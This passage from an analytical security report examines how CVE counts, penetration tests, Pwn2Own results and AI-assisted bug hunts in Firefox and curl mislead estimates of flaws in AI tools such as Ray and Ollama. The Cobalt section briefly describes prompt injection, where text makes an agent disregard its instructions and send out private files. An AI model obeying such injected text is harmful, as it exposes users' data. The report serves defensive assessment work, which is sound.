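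Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that "a portion" of the exposed servers was vulnerable or already compromised. They gave no number for either group and noted that some of the servers were honeypots. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* correctly reported the 230,000 as accessible, but also stated that attackers had compromised many servers at startups and research organisations. The original had said only that many of the *exposed* servers belonged to such organisations.

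The growth in exposure is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz compared the 2025 figure of more than 200,000 servers with "the few thousand" they saw during the first campaign. That would be far more than the tenfold rise given in a caption in the same article.

The units also differ between accounts. In 2024 Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, but told TechTarget it had observed around 500 exposed internet addresses. These figures can all be true, since one address may lead to a cluster of many machines.

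To estimate the chance that an open Ray server will be compromised, an assessor would divide the number of servers compromised by the number exposed over some period. For the second campaign, the number exposed is available (230,000), but nobody has published the number compromised. Using 230,000 for both would wrongly imply that an open server is certain to be compromised.

### The login that Ray has since added

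Anyscale delivered the promised login two years later, in version 2.52.0. A cluster can now require every machine and user to present a token, which is a secret string. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called the previous lack of token authentication "a missing layer". That was a clear change of tone from 2023, though not an admission that the old design had been a vulnerability. Saglam also wrote that the feature would ship as "an opt-out", which would normally mean on by default, but it shipped switched off, and users still had to enable it in August 2026.

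According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 made token authentication the default for clusters on a single machine. But if an operator starts a cluster from the command line and no token exists, Ray prints a warning and starts without authentication. In version 2.61, according to that release's documentation, a cluster will not start without a token unless the operator has deliberately turned authentication off. At the end of November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, was 2.60.1, so clusters of several machines still had no login by default.

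Many users will be slower to change. pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics from shortly after the release of 2.59 on 2 October, shows that versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up more than half of the previous quarter's downloads. These versions all fix the browser flaw, but none turns the login on by itself. Automated systems account for some of the downloads, so these versions' share of running clusters could be quite different.

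Everyone shares the same token, which never expires and crosses the network in readable form unless the operator adds encryption. Ray's developers still tell operators to isolate the network. Some suppliers now do this for their customers. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, for example, automatically isolates the network for every Ray cluster. A hospital that bought such a platform would depend less on its staff having read Ray's documentation.

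### How the count changes with the rule

An assessor who looked at Ray after the five reports of 2023 could have reached any of the following totals, depending on the rule.

| Who decides what counts | Flaws reported in late 2023 | Still open after updating to version 2.8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyscale | 0 | 0 |
| A scanner that ignores disputed entries | 4 | 0 |
| The full CVE catalogue | 5 | 1 |

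The single entry in the last row's final column is the missing login, which attackers used to get in during both ShadowRay campaigns. It mattered more to operators than any other item, but the first two rules leave it out, so under them an updated cluster had nothing left to fix. Even an assessor who includes it will understate it by adding it to the other four, because a total gives each entry the same weight.

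The catalogue hasn't been consistent about this behaviour either. On 26 November 2025 VulnCheck published a second CVE for it, because the new token authentication was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* scored it 9.3. Six days later VulnCheck withdrew the entry at MITRE's request. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A later edit added that it conflicted with the 2023 entry. The duplication alone could have justified the withdrawal, but the first reason given was the maker's own account of what security its product is meant to provide. The 2023 entry, about the same missing protection, remains in the catalogue as disputed.

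It is not obvious who should speak for Ray's maker. Ray became a PyTorch Foundation project in October 2025 (The Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, 2025), but Anyscale's staff have continued to explain its security decisions to users.

Disagreements like this limit how much better testing can improve an estimate. Everyone already knew how Ray behaved, so more testing would not have settled whether to count that behavior as a flaw. The maker's rule probably also reduces the number of flaws on record. If Anyscale treats a class of problems inside the cluster as ordinary bugs, researchers have less reason to look for them or to request CVE numbers. The same difficulty arises with other AI tools, including model formats that can run code when a program loads the file.

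### The same rule applied to Redis

Before Ray, early versions of the data store Redis also shipped with no password by default. Redis first appeared in 2009, and many websites use it as a cache (fast temporary storage). Those early versions accepted connections on every network interface, and the documentation told operators to keep Redis inside a trusted network. In November 2015 its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, showed how someone who could reach an open Redis server could take control of the whole machine. Attackers soon did so. Version 3.2, released in 2016, introduced a "protected mode" in which a server with default settings answers only programs on its own machine.

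Anyscale's argument that the behaviour is intended fits Ray better than it would have fitted Redis. A Ray client is supposed to run programs, whereas a Redis client is supposed to read and write data, so a Redis client that takes over the machine has gone beyond the product's purpose. But letting clients run programs also makes an open Ray cluster more dangerous, because an attacker can run code immediately.

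The comparison also shows a problem with using the documentation to decide what counts as a flaw. Redis's makers expected a trusted network both before and after 2016, so an assessor who followed that rule would record no flaw in either the old default or the new one. The count would miss a change that protected operators who had never read the documentation. An assessor who counted unsafe defaults would record one flaw in the old Redis and none in the new one, and would keep Ray's flaw in the count until version 2.61.

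Counting unsafe defaults is therefore the better rule for comparing products, although it can still mislead about a particular site. The count would overstate the danger to a hospital that had properly isolated its Ray cluster, and it would miss the danger to one that had overridden a safe default. To account for this, the assessor can record the maker's conditions for safe use separately from the flaws in the code, then check whether the hospital meets them. For Ray, the main check is whether any untrusted machine, or any browser that visits outside websites, can reach the dashboard. The hospital's staff can find this out, unlike the number of unknown flaws in the code.

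## What penetration tests and other security tests can show

To learn about unknown flaws in the code of Ray or any other tool, the hospital needs someone to search for them. Any search is a sample. It can miss a flaw because the flaw lies outside its scope (the parts of the system that the searchers may look at), because the searchers run out of time, or because they see the behaviour but their rule for recognising a failure doesn't count it.

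### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital's gateway has a serious flaw, and a 60% chance that a planned test would find the flaw if it exists. Of 100 such gateways, 50 would have a serious flaw, and the test would miss it in 20 of them. The 50 gateways without a serious flaw would also pass. Of the 70 clean results, 20 would come from flawed gateways, so a clean test lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to about 29%.

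If the test would find the flaw only 10% of the time, 45 flawed gateways pass along with the 50 sound ones, and the chance is still 47%. In general, if q is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the chance that the test would detect it, the chance after a clean result is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

The hospital could receive the same one-page letter after either test. How useful the letter is depends on d, which the assessor usually has to guess. For mature software, the assessor can base that guess partly on the flaws that earlier tests missed and somebody else later found. A new AI tool may have no earlier tests to learn from.

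### What each kind of search covers

A penetration test covers one installation, including its passwords, settings and network, so testers can find an open Ray dashboard that nobody would notice by reading Ray's code. But they have a fixed number of days and a list of permitted routes. If the hospital orders a test from the internet only, the testers won't try the route through an employee's browser that endangered Ray users. A clean result means that these testers did not get in by the permitted routes in the time they had.

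A test that finds no flaws means less if it was fully automated. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) describes a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 78% of whom reported that purely automated scanners had missed critical flaws. Cobalt sells tests by human experts, so it has a reason to publicise this, but scanners also miss disputed vulnerability entries such as Ray's, which supports the finding.

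A code audit samples source code. Auditors can find flaws in features that the hospital has switched off, or that an outside tester would need months to reach, but they don't see how the hospital has set the software up. They also miss flaws in the code itself. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz report in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* that Nvidia saw two of its products on the target list of a 2025 hacking contest and had four engineers audit them. The products were the Triton inference server and the Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. The engineers found more than 20 bugs. Contestants still broke both products with flaws Nvidia didn't know about, although its auditors had the source code, advance warning and a strong motive.

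AI tools have made audits faster but not complete. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that many contestants in the 2026 contest used coding agents for their first search, and that everyone had a high rate of false alarms at that stage. If an audit report came straight from such a tool, a person would need to check each finding, and it would be hard to tell whether a file with no findings was safe or the tool had missed something. Even a good audit covers only the version that the auditors read, and a program like llama.cpp has many new builds a day.

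Fuzzing tests a program on a sample of its possible inputs. Even billions of inputs reveal little if they all exercise the same few functions. Fuzzers also usually count only crashes, hangs and memory misuse as failures. Fuzzing is good at finding memory flaws, such as the serious one that Ventuzelo and Benazzouz's company, FuzzingLabs, found in Ollama by feeding it malformed model files. It could miss the flaw the company found in Triton, where the server built a system command from text supplied by a client, because a server can run the wrong command without crashing. It would also miss Ray's lack of a login, because Ray would run a job submitted by the fuzzer as normal. A clean result means that the tested inputs, sent to the tested entry points, caused none of the kinds of failure the fuzzer was set to detect.

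In a bug bounty, outsiders decide what to examine and for how long, and the maker normally hears only from those who find something. Even those findings may not reach the public. Between October 2024 and February 2025, FuzzingLabs found seven vulnerabilities in Ollama and reported them through Huntr, a bounty platform. Several reports went unassessed for months. One concerned the theft of access tokens. Another company's AI tool later reproduced that finding, and that company's proposed fix received the CVE. An empty bounty page could therefore mean that nobody looked, that nobody found anything, or that nobody has assessed the reports yet.

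The effort researchers put into a bounty programme also changes over time. Submissions to the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's large bounty programme, rose by 450% in a year, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). The programme's Dustin Childs attributed the increase in contest entries to researchers using AI tools. If a product had twice as many reported flaws in 2026 as in 2025, more searching could explain the whole increase.

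### The Cobalt penetration tests

The *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which Cyentia Institute produced with Cobalt, analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests, was 77%.

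The first comparison is between shares of findings, so it doesn't mean that AI systems have 2.7 times as many serious flaws. A share can rise because there are fewer minor findings. If testers report 100 flaws in an old billing system and rate 12 of them high risk, the share is 12%. If they report 25 in a new chatbot and rate 8 high risk, the share is 32%, even though the chatbot has fewer high-risk findings. Testers have had decades to build up checklists of small faults in ordinary web applications, and reporting those faults lowers the high-risk share. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether this explains much of the gap.

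The category also includes findings that other systems don't have. The most common of these is prompt injection, which makes up 37.6% of AI findings. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to disregard its instructions. Sometimes this lets an attacker break a security rule, for instance by making an agent send out private files, but in other cases the model only says something it shouldn't.

Prompt injection doesn't seem to produce the gap, however. Cobalt gives it a severity of 34.4%. If that is the share of prompt-injection findings that testers rated high risk, these findings contribute 0.376 × 34.4 ≈ 12.9 of the 32 percentage points. The other 19.1 points come from the remaining 62.4% of findings, of which about 31% must then be high risk, so leaving out prompt injection hardly changes the share. Many of the remaining findings also concern applications built around a model, such as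 programs that use the model's output without enough checks, so the data provide little information about flaws in the hospital's server software, such as vLLM or a cluster scheduler.

Prompt injection probably contributes more to the low rate of fixes. Cobalt says no simple patch exists for it, so a finding may stay open because nobody knows how to fix it or because the customer hasn't tried. Cobalt slightly overstates the backlog when it says two high-risk AI flaws stay open for each one fixed. With 38.4% resolved, the ratio is about 1.6 to one.

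The clients may also be unrepresentative. Organisations that pay for a test of their AI system may be more careful than average, or they may already suspect something is wrong. Many of the AI systems were presumably being tested for the first time, whereas a ten-year-old application may have had its worst flaws removed after earlier tests. Cobalt argues that novelty can't explain the ratio, because the ratio stayed the same for two years. But it could also stay the same if customers kept bringing in new AI systems, since each year's sample would again include many first tests.

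Cobalt sells penetration tests, so it benefits from figures that make them look necessary. That is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and Cobalt also reports an improvement from 21% to 38%, which makes the problem look less urgent. The figures are decent evidence that the flaws Cobalt's testers find in AI applications are often serious and often stay unfixed, but the hospital can't use them to estimate how many flaws to expect.

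### Pwn2Own Berlin

Pwn2Own is a contest, run by the Zero Day Initiative, in which researchers attack fully updated products on stage for prize money. The organisers introduced an AI category in Berlin in May 2025. Contestants had to run code of their choosing on the target. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* (Childs, 2025) describes this requirement as going "well beyond just prompt injections". Much of what Cobalt's testers report would therefore not have qualified for a prize.

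The Zero Day Initiative's rules for 2026 give each contestant three ten-minute attempts. The flaws must be new to both the maker and the organiser. If they aren't, the entry is a "collision" and usually earns a smaller prize. The rules for coding agents exclude the "exploitation of intended functionality". The contest also excludes a known danger in Nvidia's model converter, Megatron Bridge, and any flaw that only crashes a server.

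The table comes from the organiser's daily results. A target counts as broken if at least one contestant ran code on it, even by using a known flaw. The table leaves out entries that contestants withdrew.

| | Targets offered | Attempted | Broken | Attempts | Worked with new flaws only | Worked, but with known flaws | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
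| AI, 2026 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 26 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Mature software, 2026 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 1 | 5 |

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) lists ten AI attempts over the contest's three days, although Trend Micro elsewhere gives twelve. Seven of the ten were against Triton. Four of those seven worked only by using flaws that Nvidia already knew about and had not yet fixed. Contestants also exploited flaws in the Chroma database, Redis and the Container Toolkit, as well as in mature products such as Windows 11, Red Hat Linux and Microsoft's SharePoint.

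*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants broke LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama, Chroma, both Nvidia products they attempted, and all three coding agents on the list (Codex, Claude Code and Cursor). Oracle's Autonomous AI Database was the only AI target to survive an attempt. A Trend Micro overview lists an Oracle AI database among the broken products, but the daily results show only one attempt, which failed.

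The mature products did not do obviously better. All five attempts on Windows 11 succeeded, each with new flaws. The only attempt on Microsoft's Edge browser also succeeded, as did four of the five on Red Hat Linux, though one of those four relied partly on a known flaw. Childs's final count for the contest was 47 new flaws across all products.

This proves that serious unknown flaws existed in young AI tools and in some of the most heavily tested software in the world. The Windows result shows that long testing doesn't guarantee that software is free of serious flaws. It is much harder to use the table to compare the two kinds of software.

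Attempts failed less often against AI targets (3 of 26, or 12%) than against mature ones (5 of 18, or 28%). With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the true failure rates were equal. The tasks also differed. Contestants attacking Windows 11 or Red Hat Linux started with an ordinary account on the machine and had to gain more control, while those attacking LiteLLM started without an account, from a laptop on the same network. And not all the AI targets in the table were young, since the 2025 list included the long-established Redis.

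The success rates are high partly because contestants spend weeks looking for flaws beforehand and register once they think they have a working exploit. The table doesn't include people who looked for flaws in a product and gave up, so the 23 successes in 26 AI attempts don't mean that an attacker who picks an AI tool at random has an 88% chance of breaking into it.

Prize money affects how much effort contestants put into each target. A full attack on Edge paid $175,000 and one on the mail server Microsoft Exchange $200,000, while most AI targets carried first prizes of $20,000 to $40,000. These smaller prizes should have attracted less expert effort per target. Windows 11 paid only $30,000 and Red Hat Linux $20,000, however, and both were also broken repeatedly, which weakens the case that AI tools were defeated often because they were easier to break. Contestants also choose targets for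 convenience. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz say their team started with Ollama and Triton partly because they already knew Ollama's code and could easily run it locally.

Limited slots distort the 2026 figures further. The organiser received nearly 100 entries in the 72 hours before registration closed, and turned away researchers who had working exploits. One rejected researcher reported a Firefox flaw to its maker, Mozilla. Mozilla's fix then disabled other contestants' Firefox entries, so Firefox looked more secure at the contest than it had been a week earlier. Security Point Break cites an unverified tally that a single rejected group had 86 vulnerabilities ready in products including Ollama, LiteLLM and PyTorch.

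The clearest difference between the two groups in 2026 is in collisions, meaning attacks that involved an already known flaw. They made up 9 of the 23 successful AI attacks and 1 of the 13 successful attacks on mature software. Overlap between independent searchers can help estimate how many flaws remain, but these collisions have several causes. In 2025, Nvidia's own audit had already found the flaws that many contestants brought. In 2026, some contestants repeated flaws that others had used earlier in the same contest, and all four successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude tools involved a known flaw.

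The hospital is no safer when a tester's finding is a collision, meaning that the vendor already knew about the flaw. Nvidia knew about FuzzingLabs' Triton flaw in May 2025 but didn't release a fix until September. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8, and an attacker who found it before the fix could have used it even though Nvidia knew about it.

### "Nothing found" and "not tested"

Contestants made no attempt on stage against three AI targets on the 2026 list: the database extension pgvector, Nvidia's Dynamo and llama.cpp. A summary of flaws by product would show zero for these three and for Oracle's database, although of the four, only Oracle's database was publicly tested. In that small test, one contestant couldn't get one exploit to work in the time allowed.

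The contest's zero for llama.cpp was misleading, because about two weeks later the program still had the flaws that Tokarev and Itach reported. The results don't show whether researchers tried llama.cpp at home and failed, had an entry refused, or never looked at it.

Nobody attacked Ollama on stage in 2025 either, although it was on the target list. FuzzingLabs had found a memory flaw in it four weeks before the contest and nearly had a working exploit, but two weeks later Ollama's developers removed the flaw in a large rewrite, without announcing a fix. Trend Micro notes that frequently updated software is an awkward contest target because one release can undo weeks of work. Fast-changing AI tools may therefore get fewer public tests than their popularity suggests, and each release also adds untested code.

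Antipov (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database* that contestants broke Oracle AI Database on the first day of the next Pwn2Own, in Ireland in October 2026. This was less than five months after the failed attempt in May. The flaw they used may not have existed then, so this doesn't show that the first contestant overlooked it. But one failed attempt in May was weak evidence that the database would be secure in October.

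The two contests' totals are not comparable either. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports 98 new flaws for Ireland, about twice Berlin's 47, but Ireland's targets included phones, printers and smart home devices. The entry rules had also changed. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) capped entries at 80 and required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from the programme before, with room for up to ten newcomers.

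A private test report can have the same gap. If a supplier sends the hospital a letter saying that testers found no critical vulnerabilities, the hospital should ask which components and versions they tested, what they left out, how many days they spent, what methods they used, and what they would have counted as a finding. If the testers left out the gateway, then d is zero for the gateway, and the letter doesn't change the chance that it has a serious flaw.

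## What a record of past flaws shows

Many AI tools come without a test report of any kind. The hospital's assessor will then probably turn to the public CVE catalogue and count the entries for each tool. Roughly, the number of entries is

flaws present × share of them that somebody finds × share of those that somebody records.

Suppose one inference server has 100 flaws, of which searchers have found five and the maintainers have recorded all five. A second server has ten flaws, of which searchers have found six and the maintainers have recorded five. Both servers have five recorded flaws, but the first has 95 unknown flaws and the second has four. To tell them apart, an assessor would need to know how hard people had searched and how willing the maintainers were to record reported flaws, and makers seldom publish either.

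### Old flaws and the quiet period after release

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined whether OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code, became more secure with age. They found that 62% of the flaws reported over seven and a half years had been in the code since before that period began. Reports of these old flaws became rarer, which suggests that age helps, but their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. Reports can also become rarer because searchers have already found the flaws that their methods can detect, even if many others remain.

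In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Sandy Clark and colleagues measured the time between a product's release and its first reported vulnerability, which they called the honeymoon. Its length depended mainly on how familiar the people looking for flaws were with the product, and much less on the quality of the code. People need time to learn a new program before they can find its flaws, so even a badly written one can go a while with no reported vulnerabilities.

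A two-year-old inference server with few CVEs may still be in its honeymoon period, or just leaving it. When both studies were done, people had to learn a program largely by reading it themselves. AI models can now do much of that reading, so honeymoon periods should get shorter, at least for tools that someone chooses to search for flaws.

### The public record of AI tools

Dong and colleagues, who counted the new AI infrastructure projects on GitHub, also collected 251 flaws publicly disclosed since January 2024, all in 18 projects. Their full sample had 688 projects, so a reader could easily conclude that 97% of AI tools have no known flaws.

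The study's figure of 18 affected projects out of 688 can't serve as an estimate for AI tools in general, because of how the researchers built the sample. They found most of the projects by searching GitHub for those created since 2023. They collected the flaws separately, from advisory databases, company write-ups and bug bounty reports, and then added any affected project that the GitHub search had missed. The sample contains 12 projects created before 2023, which the search could not have returned. So at least 12 of the 18 affected projects are probably in the sample because they already had known flaws.

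The list of 18 is also unlikely to be complete. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 security advisories from GitHub's database that mentioned terms related to language models. The advisories, dated January 2025 to January 2026, covered 133 software packages, 84 of which existed mainly to run or manage language models. It is hard to reconcile 84 affected packages in about a year with 18 affected projects in more than two, even though one project can publish several packages and Dong and colleagues left out some kinds of tool, such as chat applications.

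Totals like these also depend on removing duplicates and unrelated records. Dong and colleagues reduced 597 records to 251 flaws, because several databases often describe the same flaw. Shifat and colleagues had to identify the AI software by hand, since GitHub's advisories have no field for it, and 35 of their 295 notices were about packages unrelated to language models. An assessor who searched several databases for "llm" and added up the results could easily get more than double the true number of recorded flaws.

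Most of the flaws in the GitHub study were familiar kinds. The largest group was injection, in which a program treats an attacker's input as instructions. Other common flaws were reading data unsafely when it can carry instructions and letting a user reach files outside the permitted folder. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of coding error specific to language-model software.

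This finding may mean that AI tools contain mostly ordinary mistakes, or that searchers mostly look for mistakes they already know. The study covers only disclosed flaws, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It does weaken the excuse that a project's record is thin because flaws in AI software are too strange for ordinary testers to recognise. Testers have had tools for finding injection flaws for decades, and a project with no recorded injection flaws may never have been checked for them.

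About 65% of the advisories were rated critical or high, and only 6% low. As with Cobalt's penetration tests, the high share of serious findings may arise mainly because minor ones are missing from the record. A small project with little time may write an advisory only when a flaw is serious enough to justify the work. About one advisory in five still had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

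Public entries also attract further searching. Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, says that when his project announces new CVEs, researchers immediately give them to AI models and look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. If researchers do the same with CVEs in AI tools, projects that already have entries would get more attention and those without would continue to get little. That would help explain why Dong and colleagues found an average of 14 flaws per project across 18 projects.

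### Firefox in 2026

In 2026, the makers of some mature software searched it again with much stronger tools, which helps test how much a long record of past flaws is worth. Firefox has been in public use for more than twenty years. Mozilla fuzzes the code, pays outsiders for vulnerabilities and has staff who look for flaws every day. In 2025 it shipped an average of 21.5 security fixes a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). In April 2026 it shipped 423, almost 20 times as many.

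Most of the increase came from AI models. Early in the year, Mozilla and Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, as Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports. Mozilla then built a larger system, which *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes. The system gives the model a file, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. The model can run its own tests, so it can discard suspicions that it can't reproduce. Many copies work in parallel on different files. Engineers then remove duplicates, judge how serious each flaw is and write the fixes.

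Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find the 271 flaws it fixed in Firefox 150, two releases after the first 22. This search found twelve times as many flaws as the first, though readers of the first result could reasonably have concluded that an AI search had already found most of what it could in such a heavily tested browser. Mozilla credits both the better model and its own better methods, but its figures don't show how much each contributed.

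Of the other 152 flaws fixed in April, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla's staff found 111. Staff found roughly a third of those 111 with Mythos, though the fixes went into other releases, a third with other AI models, and a third with techniques such as fuzzing. Outside reports and the older techniques therefore account for about 78 fixes, still more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Some of those outsiders were presumably using AI as well.

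One of the flaws had been present for 15 years in the code that handles a common web form element, and another had been in a document-conversion feature for 20 years. Mozilla's fuzzers had missed a third flaw for years, even though a very short web page could trigger it. These flaws were present throughout 2025, when the record showed a steady 20 to 30 fixes a month.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. "High" means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, even if nobody has a working attack. Mozilla usually bases the rating on the type of memory error, without trying to build an exploit, and assumes that someone could exploit the error with enough effort. Firefox also runs web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to take over the browser. Some of the AI reports covered only escaping the sandbox,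 and assumed that the attacker already controlled the process inside it.

An assessor who relied on the CVE catalogue would have missed nearly all of this. Mozilla grouped the flaws that its staff found in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw its staff find, because it expects the CVE rules to change. If Mozilla found the same flaws today, the catalogue could show about a hundred times as many entries for them. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

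### curl in 2026

curl is much smaller than Firefox, with about 176,000 lines of code, but it is even more widely used. Stenberg estimates that there are around 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. The project published nine CVEs in 2025, all of low or medium severity, according to Stenberg (2025), in *A curl 2025 review*.

When Mythos examined curl, the result looked like the opposite of Firefox's. Stenberg says in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the project had published 188 CVEs by then. Other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. The Mythos report of 6 May 2026 listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation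 already explained, and the team classed the last as a bug with no security consequences.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since he saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools. He also expected more flaws to turn up, and they soon did. In *The pressure*, he writes that by 26 May the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for one release. Reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and were far better than before.

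Stenberg's *Release presentation* lists 18 flaws fixed in the June release. Two were memory errors, although Mythos had reported finding no memory-safety flaws. Most of the 18 were probably already in the code that Mythos read, because the previous release had come out by early May and CVEs normally concern code that users already have. If so, Mythos found only about one in 18 of the flaws that curl's team published seven weeks later. This figure is rough because the team may already have fixed some of the 18 by the time of the scan. Still, an assessor who concluded from the scan in early May that curl had almost no flaws would have been badly wrong by the end of June.

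The later releases show how much the record also depends on the people who receive reports. The figure in the first row for 2026 comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026*. The September and October figures come from posts by Stenberg (2026).

| Period or release | Flaws published | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 9 | |
| Version 8.20.0, spring 2026 | 8 | Most in one release since a 2016 audit |
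| Version 8.21.0, 24 June | 18 | |
| Version 8.22.0, 2 September | 9 | The project accepted no reports in July |
| Version 8.23.0, 14 October | 22 | One flaw of high severity |

curl's maintainers were exhausted by June and closed their reporting form for the whole of July. They received one report all month, by private email, and Stenberg ignored it. Other projects whose security teams he belongs to saw no real slowdown, so researchers had not stopped looking for flaws in general. The September release then had half as many security fixes as the June one, even though it had taken longer to prepare. Without knowing about the closure, an assessor could easily have read the September figure as a sign that curl was running out of flaws.

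The 22 flaws in October included curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. A malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released, which might let the server run code on the user's machine. Running code this way would require many conditions to be right, and Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely. A researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with the company's new scanning service for open-source projects and reported it on 15 September.

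In early June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, projected about 60 CVEs for the year. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the project had confirmed 81 flaws by early December. His forecast was too low even though he probably knows the code better than anyone and had about three months of the new reports to go on.

### Fewer flaws left, or a poor measure

There are two ways to read these cases. One is that years of testing remove flaws, so a mature program has fewer left for a new search to find. People have used the Mythos scan of curl to support this view. The other is that a long record of past flaws was never a good measure of what remained, because it included only the flaws that searchers could find at the time. The Firefox results seem to support this second view.

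The contrast between 271 flaws in Firefox and one in curl is smaller than it looks. Multiplying the amount of code Mythos read in curl by 271 gives about 48 million lines. Firefox has tens of millions, depending on what one includes, so the number of flaws per line may have been fairly similar. The two teams also count vulnerabilities differently. Mozilla includes a memory error if it could plausibly be exploitable, while curl's team rejects findings that its documentation already covers. Also, curl had been through several AI searches before Mythos, whereas Mozilla had started large-scale AI searching only a few months earlier.

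Later events in curl count heavily against the stronger form of the first reading, that long testing had left almost nothing to find. The project went from nine published flaws in 2025 to 81 confirmed ones in 2026. PHP, a programming language that has run websites for three decades, also fits that reading poorly. Its developers patched two critical flaws on 21 October 2026, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) links to another EconoTimes report that connects the discoveries with AI-assisted research.

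Still, maturity affected what the searchers found. Nearly all of curl's new flaws were of low or medium severity, and many required combinations of settings that Stenberg thinks nobody would use. Mozilla had previously changed Firefox's design to stop a family of sandbox escapes in which web pages tampered with certain shared objects. The AI models tried that route many times and failed. Mozilla's engineers called this more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs, and it is good evidence that earlier security work had lasting effects.

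Long testing probably makes the remaining flaws harder to exploit but gives little idea of how many there are. The number of past CVEs is a poor guide to either. To judge how hard the remaining flaws are to exploit, an assessor would do better to look at whether the makers have removed whole classes of flaw, as Mozilla did, and at how serious the flaws found in recent searches were.

### Whether discovery is slowing

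Mozilla said in its April announcement that "the defects are finite," and it expects defenders to be able to find them all. If that is right, repeated searches should eventually find fewer and fewer. Mozilla also says it has not found them all yet, and its searches at the time covered only selected parts of the code.

The later Firefox figures don't show a clear decline. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that the 27 October release fixed 167 CVEs, including 108 rated high severity. That is fewer than the 271 Mythos flaws in Firefox 150 alone, but Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so fixes have less time to accumulate between releases. The October release still had nearly eight times as many fixes as an average month in 2025.

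In early November, more than six months after the first big Mythos search, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla rated high in severity. Some may have been in code written since April, and some in places Mozilla hadn't yet searched. Either way, a second searcher with a different model could still find dozens of serious flaws in a browser that Mozilla had been searching intensively since the spring.

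The rate at which flaws are confirmed in curl may have begun to slow. The project published 22 flaws with its October release, after a six-week cycle. It had published about 67 in 2026 by that release, which leaves around 14 confirmed in the seven weeks or so after it. In early November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the team confirmed only five.

But the maintainers had also raised the bar for what counts as a low-severity flaw. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that he meant to reject more reports of problems that harm no real users. The team already had a category called "lower than LOW" for bugs so unlikely to matter that it gives them no CVE. In one such case, curl could accept the wrong security certificate if the website's name began with a dot, which is not allowed in the internet's naming system. The finder appealed to MITRE, which agreed with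 curl after more than four months. The right of appeal limits how many bugs a project can dismiss this way, but the category can still grow or shrink depending on how tired the maintainers are.

So in the same year, changes to their counting rules led Mozilla to publish more entries for the same number of flaws and curl to publish fewer. The models also improved, more researchers used them, and both programs changed. To show that discovery was slowing, someone would have to repeat the same search, with the same effort and counting rule, on code that had changed only through fixes.

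### What this means for AI tools that nobody has searched this way

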